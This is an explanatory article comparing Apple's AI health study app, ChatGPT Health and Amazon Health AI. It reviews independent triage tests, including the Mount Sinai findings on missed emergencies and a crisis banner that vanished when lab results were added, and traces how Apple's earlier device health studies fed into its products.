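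OpenAI has also done a lot of testing. More than 260 physicians have reviewed example answers, and OpenAI turns their feedback into criteria for HealthBench and other tests. In a comparison OpenAI reported in June, physicians replied to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available on the free plan, above the physicians' replies and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. The result is impressive, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and a doctor writing a reply can't examine the patient.

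OpenAI also says the share of health responses that its automatic monitors flag for possible factual errors fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the starting rate. If the share fell from 1% to 0.29%, a billion responses would still include 2.9 million flagged ones. Monitors that check for false statements may also miss omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the Stanford and Harvard benchmark.

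### Amazon Health AI

Amazon launched Health AI for One Medical members in January, after a beta test that began in early 2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). In March it began opening the assistant to the wider public (Pennic, 2026). Health AI runs on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for building applications with AI models.

Amazon's Health AI differs from the other two mainly in that it can do things for the user. Amazon says it can explain lab results, book appointments and manage medications. Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* reports that it can look up a person's diagnoses, medications and history through state health information exchanges, networks that let hospitals and clinics share records. C# Corner's *Amazon Launches Health AI Agent for Prime members* reports that it can connect users who need care with a clinician by message, by video or in person.

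The three products differ in what they could do for the participant whose resting heart rate rose from 66 to 78 while their haemoglobin was low. If the blood test is in their medical records, Amazon's Health AI could find it and book the appointment they need. ChatGPT Health could access both the blood test and the heart rate, but OpenAI's announcements don't describe a way to book a visit. Apple's study app might also access both, but Apple says only that the app will direct people to a clinician or other help.

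Quick access to a doctor can't make up for errors in judging urgency. If Health AI classified a dangerous asthma attack as non-urgent, it might book an appointment for the next day, making the bad advice easier to follow.

Amazon also makes money from some of the care its assistant recommends. Amazon's One Medical charges by the visit or through an annual subscription, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon launches Agentic AI-enabled health assistant*. Fierce Healthcare reports that Amazon offers Prime members free virtual care, which weakens the incentive to recommend unnecessary visits but doesn't remove it. An outside test of how often Health AI recommends such visits would be especially useful.

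According to C# Corner, Amazon says that its assistant complies with HIPAA, that chats don't automatically go into medical records and that it doesn't sell personal health data.

TechTarget reports that Anthropic announced Claude for Health, which has features for consumers and healthcare providers, shortly after ChatGPT Health. Microsoft's consumer product is called Copilot Health, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Google began testing a health coach based on its Gemini model with some Fitbit subscribers in October 2025.

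### The three side by side

| | Apple's study app | ChatGPT Health | Amazon Health AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Up to 200,000 US adults aged 21 or over with a recent iPhone | US users aged 18 or over, on free and paid plans | One Medical members from January; US consumers from March |
| Source of answers | OpenEvidence's AI, with links to journal articles | OpenAI's general-purpose models, plus any connected data | AI models on Amazon Bedrock, plus medical records |
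| Personal data used | HealthKit data, if the participant agrees | Apple Health, hospital records, One Medical, Function Health | Diagnoses, medications and medical history |
| Link to care | Directs people to a clinician or other help | Helps people prepare for visits and suggests when to seek care | Books visits, manages prescriptions and connects people to clinicians |
| Privacy | No AI training on study data; OpenEvidence deletes questions within 24 hours; Apple has announced no limit for itself | No training or ad targeting with connected data; deletes it within 30 days of disconnection | Amazon says it complies with HIPAA and doesn't sell health data |
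| How the company earns | No revenue announced; findings could inform Apple's products | Subscriptions, and advertising elsewhere in ChatGPT | Visits, subscriptions and prescriptions |
| Published evidence | Tests of OpenEvidence's product for doctors, not of the app | OpenAI's own tests and an independent triage test | Company descriptions; the triage test of ChatGPT Health didn't include it |

### The Mount Sinai test

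The claim that ChatGPT Health misses 52% of emergencies comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, ran the test on 9–11 January, days after ChatGPT Health launched, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February.

They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results or vital signs. They then ran each of the 60 descriptions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether they reported someone else's opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians set the right level using clinical guidelines. For half the descriptions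 they accepted two neighbouring levels, and for the other half only one:

| Right level of care | Descriptions | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did worst on the least and most urgent cases. It told most patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. When patients needed emergency care, it told them to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

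Those 64 responses came from just four descriptions of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One ChatGPT Health explanation described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

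The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 lowers its miss rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The true rate among users could be higher or lower than either figure, depending on which emergencies they have and how they describe them. OpenEvidence missed only 12.5% in the later test with these descriptions, but that rate probably depends on the same four cases.

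The results are also relevant to Apple's hope that personal data will improve answers. Adding lab results and other findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. For example, it told a patient with a sore throat to stay at home all 16 times when the description included a negative strep test, but only three out of 16 times when the description left out the test results.

Extra data didn't help in emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed 47% of them when given only symptoms and 56% when given the extra data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but told them to wait in five of 16 when it also had lab results. It described the ketoacidosis as early or mild, although the condition is always an emergency.

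Irrelevant data even seemed to switch off a guardrail. In one test, a 27-year-old patient wrote about having thought of taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner all 16 times when the message contained no test results, but never when it included normal ones, although normal blood tests don't show whether someone is in danger of suicide. The researchers tried 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts in all, and the banner appeared for only four. Apple should test its guardrails both with and without HealthKit data, since it could otherwise miss a problem like this.

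Reassuring or alarmed comments from friends and family also influenced the advice. In cases where two levels were acceptable, these comments raised the share of recommendations that changed, from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all of them stayed within the acceptable range. The researchers found no clear effect of race or sex, but the test was too small to rule one out.

### OpenAI's reply and a partial retest

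OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gives a misleading picture of real-world performance. The prompt did require the model to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this format may have kept ChatGPT Health from qualifying its advice more. But they argue that it is unlikely to perform better in practice, because real patients give less complete information than the study's descriptions did.

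Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much the format mattered. They couldn't use ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so they gave the same 60 descriptions to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the four emergency descriptions, the miss rate varied widely with the format:

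| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, with a choice of four levels | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |

The free-text answers may have been better than their scores suggest. In the patient-style version, the graders put every missed answer in the 24–48 hour category, though many of these answers told the patient to be seen that same day. In the ketoacidosis case without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones (acids that build up in the blood) immediately and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. This advice is much safer than telling someone they have two days to see a doctor.

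In about 60% of all free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. A real patient could have replied, but the test ended after one message. This supports OpenAI's complaint about the format, although a conversation only helps if the patient answers correctly and the model changes its advice in response.

Part of the disagreement may be among doctors. A physician on the retest team doubted that the patient with asthma needed to go to the emergency department immediately. Excluding that case would remove most of the 52%.

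The retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health performs well, because it used different models and ran each case only once or twice per model in each format. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued that more natural messages improved the models' performance, but in the full retest, patient-style messages with free-text answers scored slightly worse than the original prompts.

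The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. The crisis banner's disappearance is probably the more serious finding, because the researchers used the same answer format with and without the test results, so the format can't explain it.

### Have newer models become safer?

A newer test covers respiratory problems, where ChatGPT Health had done badly. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in four of 50 high-risk responses, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. This is encouraging for OpenAI, but it doesn't show an improvement from 52% to 8%, because the researchers used different cases and tested general-purpose models rather than ChatGPT Health.

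*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses real conversations instead of written cases. The researchers recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. They judged each answer both on its own and in light of what ChatGPT could have known about the person from earlier messages. For example, a dose that is safe for most adults could be dangerous for someone who had mentioned kidney disease the week before.

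They found that safety didn't improve as OpenAI upgraded its models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's reports of rapid progress, but the conversations end in February 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant. The users were also outside the United States and had no access to the current version of ChatGPT Health. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model with higher benchmark scores gives users safer advice.

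The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health and other consumer tools, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### The case for releasing first

People were asking chatbots about their health long before these products existed. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of US adults who had used LLMs for health questions had uploaded personal medical information. If OpenAI had held back ChatGPT Health for a year, many of them would have kept pasting lab results into ordinary chats, with weaker privacy protections. Apple's caution doesn't stop people from sharing health data with chatbots either, since iPhone owners can connect Apple Health to ChatGPT.

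Releasing a product also shows how people use it. OpenAI learned that most health conversations happened outside the Health space, which it might not have learned from a laboratory study. Public access also let outside researchers at Mount Sinai test ChatGPT Health within days. A team that wanted to test Apple's app would have to enrol as participants, which might distort the study's data.

But users bear the consequences of any mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users, or 300,000 people, describes an emergency, and ChatGPT wrongly tells 8% of them to wait. That would be 24,000 people a week. The harm would depend on what people would have done without ChatGPT. If 6% of the 300,000 would have waited anyway, ChatGPT would be delaying care for 6,000 more people a week, but if 10% would have waited, it would be helping 6,000 more people get care in time.

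These numbers are invented. OpenAI can't get the real ones from its usage data alone, because that data covers only people who used ChatGPT. The Oxford trial had a comparison group, but a company that has released its product to everyone will find it harder to recruit one.

### The case for studying first

Apple's participants have agreed to take part in research. Apple has also said what it wants to learn, including whether people understand the AI's answers and what they do afterwards. OpenAI's monitors can flag a false statement in a chat, but they can't detect whether someone misread an accurate answer and stopped taking their medicine.

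A study also limits how many people an error can affect. With the same invented rates, and if everyone in a full study used the app each week, Apple's app would wrongly tell about 16 people a week to wait. That is far fewer than 24,000, but the risk to each user would be the same. Participants learn about that risk when they consent, but consenting doesn't reduce it. In this respect the study is a kind of release, because Apple is giving live medical answers to as many as 200,000 people before it has published any test of those answers.

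The results of Apple's study may also be out of date when they come out. Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health with a version of GPT-5 mini in January, and by July OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 Instant to free users and GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ones. Apple's study should last more than a year, and analysing and publishing the results will take more time. Its findings about people will probably stay relevant longer than its findings about the AI. For example, if participants rarely open the links to journal articles, a new model is unlikely to change that.

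The two approaches are more alike than they look, because OpenAI kept ChatGPT Health to a limited group for more than six months and Amazon tested Health AI for about a year before launching it. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that there is a real need for these tools, and that safety testing should show where they fail so that developers can add guardrails. Companies could expand access in stages, with an independent test before each expansion.

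The Mount Sinai results came out five months before the July launch, and the researchers published their prompts and ChatGPT Health's responses. OpenAI could have run the 960 prompts again and published the new results, but its launch announcement doesn't mention the study. Apple could run the same prompts through its study app now, without waiting for participants to complete surveys.

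## How have Apple's health studies fed into its products?

Apple has run large health studies through its devices since 2017. The first, the Apple Heart Study, led to the Apple Watch's irregular pulse notifications, which Apple released before it had published any of the study's results. The FDA authorised the notifications in September 2018, after Apple sent it early data from the study. The full results appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine* 14 months later.

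### The Apple Heart Study

The study tested whether the watch could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes and often has no symptoms. In a technical paper, Apple (2020) explains how the feature works. Every two to four hours, if the wearer is still enough, the watch shines green light into the wrist to detect each pulse of blood and plots the time between heartbeats. If the plot looks irregular, the watch makes more plots, at least 15 minutes apart. It notifies the wearer if five of six consecutive plots within 48 hours look irregular, and starts over if two plots look regular first.

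Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, enrolled 419,297 people over eight months. All of them had said that they didn't have atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 participants (0.52%) received a notification. The researchers offered these people a remote consultation and, if it wasn't an emergency, mailed them a patch that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for up to a week. Most never got that far, as the figures in Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) show:

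| Step | People | Share of those notified |
|---|---|---|
| Received a notification | 2,161 | 100% |
| Attended the first remote consultation | 945 | 44% |
| Were sent a patch | 658 | 30% |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 | 21% |

The largest loss of participants came at the first step, where 1,216 people never started a consultation, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. They had volunteered for a heart study and had just learned that they might have a heart problem. Apple will probably have at least as much trouble getting participants in the new study to report what happened after they asked about something minor, such as a cough.

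The patches showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of the 450 people. The other 66% did not necessarily have false alarms, because early atrial fibrillation often comes and goes. People put the patch on an average of 13 days after the notification, so an episode could easily have ended by then.

Perez and colleagues also looked at people who got another notification while wearing the patch. In 84% of these cases, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at the time. This figure is probably too high for a first notification, although Stanford Medicine's *Apple Heart Study demonstrates ability of wearable technology* (2019) presents it as the accuracy of notifications in general. People who get a second notification are more likely to have frequent episodes, and nobody was wearing a patch at the first one.

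The study also couldn't show how many cases the watch missed, because only people who received a notification got a patch. Stanford Medicine (2019) took the low notification rate, 0.52%, as reassurance that the watch wouldn't alarm too many healthy people. That is reasonable, but at that rate the watch would still notify 52,000 people out of ten million users.

Of the 1,376 warned participants who returned a survey after 90 days, 57% had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study. Healio reports that 28% of that group started a new medication and 36% had further tests. Without a comparison group, the researchers couldn't tell whether any of this prevented strokes, and they called for more research on patients' outcomes. Fifteen percent of respondents also admitted that they'd had atrial fibrillation before they enrolled, which shows a weakness in relying on what people say about themselves.

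### Authorised before the results came out

The dates show how closely the study and the product overlapped:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2017 | The Heart Study begins |
| 7 August 2018 | Apple completes a report on early data from the study |
| 9 August 2018 | The FDA receives Apple's application |
| 11 September 2018 | The FDA authorises the feature |
| December 2018 | Apple releases it with watchOS 5.1.2 |
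| March 2019 | Researchers present the first full results |
| November 2019 | *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes them |

The FDA had up to 120 days to decide and took 33. Apple's application included a "sub-study" of 226 participants who had enrolled by 22 June 2018, received a notification and worn a patch. Of these, 57 got another notification while wearing the patch. The ECG confirmed atrial fibrillation in 45 of the 57 (78.9%), and showed atrial fibrillation or another clinically relevant rhythm problem in 56. Because the group was so small, the margin of error on the 78.9% is about 11 percentage points, and the later figure of 84% falls well within it.

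So the study enrolled more than 400,000 people, but its main evidence for the product came from 57 of them. This is less of a weakness than it seems, because the notification is rare and Apple needed a huge study to find enough people who received it. Apple had also tested the algorithm beforehand on about 2,300 people without atrial fibrillation and more than 500 with it. Only 2.6% of the sub-study's participants were Black, which matters because darker skin absorbs more of the sensor's green light. Apple tested the effect of skin tone separately in 1,124 people and reports no significant difference in accuracy.

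Apple kept the sub-study's results from the main study's investigators while their work continued. Participants had agreed to let Apple use their data in a regulatory submission and for commercial purposes.

By the time the Heart Study began, Apple had already built most of the feature and needed evidence that it worked. It released the feature about a year after enrolling the first participant. The new study should last longer than that, so on the same schedule, Apple could launch a health adviser before the study ends, though there is no public sign that it has one ready.

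### The studies of 2019

In November 2019 Apple opened three more studies, on hearing, women's health and movement. The studies have produced a lot of published research, but most of them are harder to trace to a particular feature.

The University of Michigan runs the Apple Hearing Study with Apple. In 2020, its researchers reported that participants' average daily noise exposure fell by about three decibels during the first pandemic lockdowns. Apple had released its Noise app, which warns about loud surroundings, two months before the study began. In 2024, Apple added a hearing test and a hearing aid feature to its AirPods Pro 2 earphones. The FDA cited a separate clinical trial with 118 participants for the hearing aid feature. The larger Hearing Study may have helped Apple understand how common hearing problems are, but it wasn't the main evidence that the hearing aid feature worked.

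Researchers in the Apple Women's Health Study, run with Harvard, used more than 165,000 menstrual cycles from about 12,600 participants to show how cycle length varies with age, ethnicity and weight. They also found that Covid vaccination lengthened cycles slightly and temporarily. Apple released its Cycle Tracking feature before the study. This year's version can tell users aged 40 and over when changes in their cycle suggest perimenopause, the years leading up to menopause. The study seems an obvious source of data for this, but Apple (2026) doesn't mention the study in its September press release about the feature.

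The Apple Heart and Movement Study, with Brigham and Women's Hospital and the American Heart Association, has the clearest link to products. Apple says in the same release that it used data from this study to develop the readiness score on its newest watches. The score runs from 0 to 10 and combines recent activity, sleep and measurements such as heart rate to suggest how hard wearers should push themselves that day. Apple also drew on the study for the sleep score it introduced in 2025. In research published that year, Apple scientists trained an AI model on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 of the study's participants and used it to predict a range of health conditions.

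An ECG can show whether a watch was right about atrial fibrillation, but no medical test measures "readiness". Apple can use data from a very large group to learn what is normal, and perhaps which patterns precede a bad night or a slow run, but not to show that someone who scores 3 and takes the day off will be healthier as a result.

### The Apple Health Study and blood pressure

The Apple Health Study, which opened in February 2025, is much broader than the others. It looks for connections between data from Apple's devices and many areas of physical and mental health, and Apple planned to run it for at least five years. It doesn't appear to have produced major published results or led to a feature yet.

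In September 2025 the FDA cleared another watch feature, which warns people about possible high blood pressure. The watch uses its optical sensor to look for patterns over 30 days in how blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, but doesn't measure blood pressure directly. Apple trained the algorithm on data from several studies with more than 100,000 participants in total, then tested it on about 2,000 people who also used a blood pressure cuff at home. The Apple Health Study had been open for only seven months, so it probably contributed little.

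In that test, the feature detected about 41% of people with high blood pressure and wrongly warned about 8% of those without it. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 users have high blood pressure without knowing it. The watch would correctly warn 82 of them, miss 118, and wrongly warn 64 of the other 800. A warning would be a good reason to buy a blood pressure cuff, but getting no warning would be only weak evidence of normal blood pressure. Apple chose to miss many cases to keep false alarms down, which is sensible for a device that millions of healthy people wear, provided they don't assume that they're fine because the watch hasn't warned them.

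### How the new study differs

Apple's earlier studies mostly checked sensors against medical measurements or used sensor readings to learn about health. Apple still does this kind of research. It tested its latest heart rate sensor and several rivals against an ECG chest strap, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign*. But clinicians, who often disagree, have to judge whether an AI's answer about headaches is correct, complete and clear, because no instrument can measure this.

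A watch notification is also much simpler than a chatbot's answer. Everyone with an irregular pulse gets essentially the same message, so Apple can test the wording once. Even so, the FDA (2018) worried that users might misinterpret the feature or rely on it too much. Someone with a fluttering chest might stay at home because the watch hadn't warned them, or a patient might change their heart treatment based on what it showed. The FDA therefore required tests showing that users could interpret the notification correctly and know when to seek care.

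Apple's new study examines much the same question for text, where it is far harder to answer because the app constantly writes new answers. Apple could test whole types of answers, such as advice to wait and see, and look for wording that people regularly misread.

Apple could develop the readiness score directly from participants' data, but it has promised not to train AI models on data from the new study. It can still use the findings to change a product's design. For example, if participants kept missing warnings at the end of long answers, Apple could move the warnings to the top.

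### The health coach that Apple reportedly scaled back

Bloomberg has reported since 2023, citing unnamed sources, that Apple was working on an AI health coach. Gurman's *Apple is working on an AI health coach* (2023) described a service that would help people with exercise, eating and sleep. In March 2025 Gurman reported that the coach would be part of a new version of the Health app and use data from people's devices to make personal recommendations. Apple was training the AI with physicians on its staff and might release it as early as spring or summer 2026, according to a summary of that report in MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025). Apple had also reportedly built a studio in Oakland, California, to film educational videos with cardiologists, nutritionists and other specialists, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly scales back plans for AI-powered health coach*. Fitt Insider's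 *Apple Rethinks AI Health Strategy* (2026) adds food tracking to the list of planned features.

Apple then wound down the project, code-named Mulberry, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Is Scaling Back Plans for AI-Based Health Coach Service* (5 February 2026). Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that Apple would instead add some of the planned features to the Health app one at a time.

Apple reportedly scaled back its AI health coach because of competition. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, had taken over the health division when Jeff Williams retired in late 2025. The Decoder's *Apple scales back AI health coach* reports that Cue told colleagues Apple needed to move faster. iClarified's *Apple Scales Back Standalone AI Health Coach* (2026) reports that he thought the existing plan couldn't compete with newer rivals such as Oura and Whoop, which make wearable health trackers. Both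 articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so neither independently confirms it.

Later events fit the report fairly well. Apple showed no health coach at its developer conference in June, and TechRadar's *watchOS 27 may have improved the Apple Watch's AI features* (2026) found the AI health features Apple did show weaker than Google's. Burkhardt's *Will Apple’s ‘revamped’ Health app with AI health coach debut next month?* (2026) describes how rumours of a coach returned before the September product launch. Apple announced a redesigned Health app without a coach by that name, though some of its features resemble the reported plans.

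If Bloomberg's sources are right, Apple gave up on a full coach of its own about nine months before it opened a study that relies on OpenEvidence's medical AI. Apple may prefer to get medical knowledge from a partner, or it may just want to know how people use AI answers to health questions before it tries again.

### The new Health app and Siri

The redesigned Health app uses Apple Intelligence to summarise a person's heart, sleep, fitness and other data throughout the day. It also recommends changes, such as adjusting a bedtime routine after several late nights. A Longevity tab includes "Health Age", which compares measurements like resting heart rate with what is typical for the user's age and can include lab results. Users in the United States will be able to buy a blood test covering more than 50 biomarkers for $119.

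Someone whose test measures LDL, often called "bad" cholesterol, will get a video in which a clinical expert explains the result and how to improve it if necessary. Experts can check a video once before anyone watches it, which avoids some of the problems with a chatbot. But viewers can't ask the video whether the advice still applies if they are pregnant or already take a cholesterol drug, and Apple's September release doesn't describe a way to ask the Health app such questions.

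Cipriani (2026) reports in *Apple’s new Health app returns in the first iOS 27.3 beta* that Apple removed the new app from iOS 27.2 shortly before the update's release. The app returned in a test version on 3 November, 12 days before the study opened, and Apple still planned to release it by the end of the year. If it does, iPhone owners will get AI-generated health recommendations long before the study can show how well people understand them.

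People can already ask Siri health questions. In June Apple announced Siri AI, a more conversational version of the assistant that can answer questions from the web "on virtually any topic". Someone who asks it about a headache might get an answer from ordinary websites, while a study participant who asks the same question gets one based on medical journals. If the study goes well, Apple could use OpenEvidence's technology to improve Siri's health answers. But Apple hasn't said whether it will bring that technology, or the study's findings, to Siri or the Health app.
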